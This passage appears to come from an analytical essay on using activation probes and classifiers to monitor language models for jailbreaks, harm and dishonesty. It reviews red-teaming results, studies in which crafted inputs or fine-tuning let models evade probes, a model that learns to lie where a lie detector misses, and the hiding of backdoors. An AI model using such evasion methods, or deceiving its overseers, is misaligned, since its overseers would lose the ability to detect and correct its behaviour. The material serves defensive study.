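$$P(\text{gets through} \mid M) = P(z_{\text{probe}} \le t \mid M) + P(z_{\text{probe}} > t \text{ and } z_{\text{final}} \le u \mid M)$$

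Suppose 1,000 attacks fool the model. The probe fails to escalate 20 of them, and the combined score is too low to stop 10 of the remaining 980, so 30 get through. Even a perfect second stage would stop only 10 of those 30, because the other 20 never reach it. If jailbreaks that fool the model also lower the probe's score, the shared failures would be among those 20.

The probe also has slightly more than half the weight in the final score. If the system blocks exchanges with a combined score above 0, an exchange that scores −2 on the probe and 2 on the classifier gets −0.2 and is allowed, although the classifier alone would have blocked it. A developer who worried mainly about shared failures could let the classifier alone decide every escalated case, but would lose the gain from averaging, which was substantial on Anthropic's test attacks.

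The low first threshold is the main protection against this problem. The 1.4% success rate comes from a probe that refused 0.1% of harmless conversations. A probe that can flag 5.5% of traffic should miss fewer attacks, though Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many. In their experiment with Sonnet 4, such a cascade let through fewer attacks than the small classifier did alone, using about a hundredth of the compute. At least on those attacks, combining the two monitors helped despite the attacks the probe failed to escalate.

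### What red-teaming of the whole system found

Fixed test sets can't show how a system holds up when people look for new ways past it. Anthropic therefore offered rewards of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked on eight target questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report results for four generations of the system:

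| System | Contains a probe | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | No | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | No | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | No | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | Yes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

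The system with the probe had the lowest rate. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

One vulnerability is too little data to show that the probe made the system safer. If the new cascade were as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none almost half the time. At the oldest system's rate, the average would be 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but attackers build on their earlier attempts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

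The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the target questions between campaigns. The new cascade refused more real traffic than the two-classifier cascade, which may explain some of its robustness. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade using automated tools and a lot of effort, so a reward programme can miss vulnerabilities that more determined attackers would find.

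The results show that adding a probe and relying on it to screen all traffic didn't make the system obviously easier to break. If jailbreaks that fooled Sonnet 4.5 had routinely also fooled its probe, the participants should have found more than one serious vulnerability in 1,736 hours.

### Probes in late 2026

Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models in both studies, but Anthropic still used a similar arrangement in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safeguards against harmful cybersecurity work in which a probe screens all traffic. When the probe flags something, the system again combines the probe's verdict with that of a separate language-model classifier to decide whether to block it. Most products pass requests flagged by the system to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, also has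 cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The probe in the January design looked for jailbreak attempts, whereas the probe on Fable 5.1 escalates any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity. This difference could reduce shared failures. A jailbreak that makes an attack seem like legitimate work may still leave the subject obvious. In that case, a probe for the subject would escalate the request even if the model had misjudged the intent, and the classifier would then assess it separately. This wouldn't help if the jailbreak also hid the subject from the model. Nobody has published a comparison of the two kinds of probe on the same jailbreaks.

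Outside testers have found the combined safeguards hard to get past. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or borderline queries, and both were borderline. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). Its testers never got one from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by also using a second, weaker model.

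Anthropic reviewed those four sessions and concluded that the requests to Fable 5.1 were within its policy. If so, a probe and a separate classifier that both enforced the policy perfectly would have allowed those requests. Their results would match because both used the same definition of harm, even if they computed those results differently.

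## Inputs and training that target the probe

The coincident-failure ratio is an average over a set of attacks, so it says little about an attacker who chooses which attacks to use. Let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ again be the chances that attack $x$ fools the model and gets past the monitor, independently for any given $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the share of attacks that take the form $x$. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,a(x)\,b(x)$$

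An attacker controls $\pi$ and can put all the weight on the single attack with the highest $a(x)b(x)$, so the safeguards' performance on other attacks makes no difference. The risk then depends on whether any attack defeats both safeguards, how much work it takes to find, and whether the answer it produces is still useful.

Here are the four outcomes for 10,000 attacks in an invented example. In the first column, attackers try many different attacks. In the second, one attacker has found an attack that defeats both safeguards and reuses it.

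| Outcome | Many different attacks | One chosen attack, reused |
|---|---|---|
| Model complies, alarm | 990 | 0 |
| Model complies, no alarm (shared failure) | 10 | 9,000 |
| Model refuses, alarm | 8,910 | 0 |
| Model refuses, no alarm | 90 | 1,000 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 1 | 1 |

Shared failures rise from 0.1% of attacks in the first column to 90% in the second, but the ratio is 1 in both. In the first, the safeguards fail independently, and in the second, the monitor misses every attack, so its miss rate can't be any higher on the attacks that fool the model. Independence still helps the developer because someone trying attacks at random would need about 1,000 attempts to find the first shared failure, although an attacker has to find it only once.

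Bailey and colleagues found that inputs optimised against probes cut the probes' recall from 100% to 0% while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. Evading the probes also made the model worse at a complex task, writing SQL code. This drop in performance hinders attackers who need skilled work from the model more than those who need only a few facts.

Results vary between models. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model's answer caught 65% of the inputs chosen to lower its score, while a probe on a Mistral model caught none of the attacks adapted to it. A probe that works well on ordinary prompts can still miss attacks. The middle-layer probe that missed all of Alotaibi and Ahmed's fluently worded attacks had separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93.

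A model can also learn to evade monitors. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) fine-tuned a model that reduced recall to 4% on monitors not used in its training.

### Retraining the probe or the model

The obvious repair is to train the probe on attacks that fool it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports trying this in 12 settings, with probes that estimate a model's confidence on questions about images. None of the retrained probes was both informative and robust. Lyons Keenan and colleagues refitted their monitors to the evasive model's activations. This restored full accuracy on ordinary responses, but the monitors still caught only about 15% of the responses where the model was evading them.

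Obfuscated adversarial training aims to make the probe harder to evade by changing the model. The developer keeps the probe fixed, repeatedly searches for disturbances that fool it, and updates the model's weights until the probe detects the harm despite them.

Tests in 2026 on two Llama 3.2 models trained this way, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, suggest that it does no more than that. The probes caught every response to attacks that did not target them. When attacks did target them, the probes caught 22% of responses from the smaller model and 62% from the larger at the lowest level of attack effort, and none from either at the highest. At that highest level, the answers were nearly as harmful as those from attacks that did not target the probes, scoring 0.81 against 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

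The training gave both models components that strengthen the signal along the probe's direction. Removing the part aligned with that direction lowered the probe's score, so that part was helping the monitor. In the smaller model, it kept responding under attack, but its contribution was tiny compared with the change the attack caused. In the larger model, its contribution shrank as the attacks got stronger. There was only one trained model of each size, and the attacks needed access to the model's internals that users of an online service don't have.

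### Using a probe's score to train the model

Training can make a probe fail even when no one is attacking it. If a developer rewards a model for a low probe score, training will reinforce whatever lowers the score, whether or not the behaviour improves.

Suppose each activation vector had two numbers, with harmful answers at (2, 2) and harmless ones at (−2, −2), and the probe used only the first number. Training could move the harmful answers to (−2, 2). The probe would then classify them as harmless, although the second number still distinguishes them. If the developer refits the probe, the new probe will use the second number, and the model has to change that too. Eventually harmful answers must either disappear or become indistinguishable from harmless ones to any probe of that type. Some researchers therefore want to keep probes out of training, so that they remain an independent check.

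*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests which of the two happens. At each step, the model writes answers and one or more probes score every token. The model's weights then change to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\ 1 + z_k(h_t)\bigr) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $T$ is the set of answer tokens, $h_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, and $z_k$ is the score from probe $k$, which is positive for harmful or dishonest text. The first term reaches zero once every probe scores every token at −1 or lower. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on ordinary requests. In one version the probes stay fixed, and in the other the researchers update them after every change to the model.

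The harmfulness experiments used a Llama model whose refusals the researchers had disabled and a Mistral model with no safety training. With fixed probes, the probe term fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability stayed close to the original. Updated probes also raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a test of whether the model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Using several linear probes together gave the best result.

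The researchers then trained new probes from scratch on the finished models. The new harmfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROCs were 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. So training against the probes hadn't removed the information in general. But the new probes were tested on held-out examples from the same dataset they were trained on, which doesn't establish whether they would catch the harmful answers that the retrained model still gives, the ones that matter for shared failures.

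The harmfulness training also made some answers odd. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a "bomb" dish is a delicious one. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses, and many others were garbled, especially from Mistral. The honesty training didn't have this problem. The harmfulness training was hard to undo, though. Removing the refusal direction raised standard Llama's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the probe-trained models' scores by no more than 0.07. None of the jailbreaks tested in the paper were adapted to the new training.

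### When a lie detector helps to label the training data

A developer can also use a probe less directly, to help choose which answers the model learns from. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. They simulated human labellers who prefer a lie unless a probe flags it. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

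If the probe has recall $r$ and the model lies at random, the average reward for a lie is

$$2(1-r) - r = 2 - 3r$$

This is less than the reward for the truth whenever recall exceeds one-third. Yet when the model learned by generating its own answers and receiving rewards for them, it lied most of the time unless recall was above roughly 70% to 75%. At 57% recall, 93% of its answers were lies, and at 95% recall, 8% were. The gap between one-third and 70% suggests that the model had learned which lies the probe misses, rather than lying at random. As with a deliberate attacker, average recall mattered less than whether the model could easily find the misses.

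Two changes to the training made the model more honest. When it learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, without exploring, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of probe recall. A strong penalty for departing from the original model brought lies close to zero with a probe that had about 70% recall. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, but at the weakest setting they all followed the same stilted template, so evasion again lowered the quality of the output.

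Cundy and Gleave recommend recall above 90%, limited exploration, a strong penalty and another monitor that is not used in training. They also found that many of the undetected lies scored well above truthful answers but just under the probe's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have produced more false positives.

### Combining detectors that differ

If evading one detector makes an input more visible to another, a developer can run both and raise an alarm when either flags the input. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, built such a system from four detectors that learn a model's usual attention patterns on harmless inputs and flag anything unusual. One measures departures from those patterns along linear directions. Two are autoencoders, networks that compress a pattern and then reconstruct it, usually poorly if the pattern is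 unfamiliar. The fourth checks whether features vary together as they normally do.

The detector was tested on five models with hidden backdoors, before and after the models were trained to make their harmful attention patterns resemble harmless ones. On the first of two benchmarks, its average accuracy fell from 98.9% to 89.8%, with a low of 69.1% for Llama-3-8B. The same training raised the accuracy of a separate linear detector on Llama-3 from 34% to 100%, which is good evidence that hiding information from one detector can expose it to another.

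The second benchmark is harder to interpret. The paper's main results give an average accuracy of 82.1%, but its limitations section gives scores below 38% for every method. The 82.1% also depends on a very sensitive threshold, only half a standard deviation above the average harmless score. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a single detector would flag about 31% of harmless inputs at that threshold, and the other three would add their own false alarms. The models also had not been trained to evade all four detectors at once, which a determined attacker would try to do.

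Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that a model trained to evade one type of monitor mostly failed to evade two other types. They doubt this protection would last, because another form of evasion worked about equally well against all three.

*BASIS* (2026) uses a cascade of probes to defend against prompt injection. One probe detects planted instructions and another predicts whether the model will follow them. The most effective attack targeted the second probe, cutting its recall from 94.0% to 73.3% and raising the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 24.0%. The cascade stopped all the other adaptive attacks, but each test included only 50 attacks, so these results are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

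### Keeping part of the probe secret

Attackers who don't have a developer's probe can train their own, and it will probably find much the same direction. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this by choosing the direction at random. A secret key generates a vector $w$, and the developer fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards $w$ when an answer violates the policy and away from it otherwise. The monitor then averages the cosine similarity over the answer's tokens, giving later tokens more weight:

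$$c_t = \frac{h_t \cdot w}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a probe built with the wrong key should be a poor guide to the real probe.

The researchers ran one automated attack method in two ways, either ignoring the monitor or targeting a stand-in for it. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the higher of the two shares, since an attacker can choose either way.

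| Monitor | Attack ignores the monitor | Attack aims at a stand-in | Attacker's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (separate) | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard (separate) | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Probe with a secret key | 68% | 37% | 68% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the drop to 37%, but an attacker who ignored the keyed probe would evade it 68% of the time. The key seems to remove the benefit of rehearsing against a stand-in without making the probe strong. The keyed probe is still the best of the four monitors against this attack. Evasion of the ordinary probe rises from 75% to 93%, which confirms that keeping an ordinary probe private offers little protection when attackers have the underlying model.

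Targeting several keys at once did not help the attackers much. Of 1,000 candidate attacks, 16 evaded detectors with four different keys, and 6 of those also evaded a fifth. The fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on seven benchmarks by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers did not test attackers who can query the real detector.

### Whether a separate monitor would help

Users of Claude or Gemini have much less access than these attacks relied on, since they have neither the weights nor the probe. The people who tried to break Anthropic's deployed cascade found only one serious vulnerability. These are good reasons not to apply the fall from 100% to 0% directly to a commercial service. They are less reassuring for open models, and they don't address evasion by the monitored model itself, which computes the activations that the probe depends on.

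Separate monitors can also be evaded. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through 3% of attacks from one method but 19% from another that used a thirtieth of the search effort. The lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's study was in effect a separate monitor, because it used the original model's activations instead of those of the model being trained. The trained model evaded it through the wording of its answers, which was the only way it could.

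Running both kinds of monitor adds protection only if defeating one leaves the other working. Ideally, changing an attack to evade one monitor makes the other more likely to flag it, as Chaudhary and Barez found with some of their detectors.

Only an attack on the whole system can measure this, and most of these defence studies attacked one detector or one kind of detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite other researchers who defeated a complete pipeline of safeguards. Their own tests also show that extra safeguards can lead to more refusals of ordinary users' harmless requests. From separate measurements, they expected their full stack to refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.
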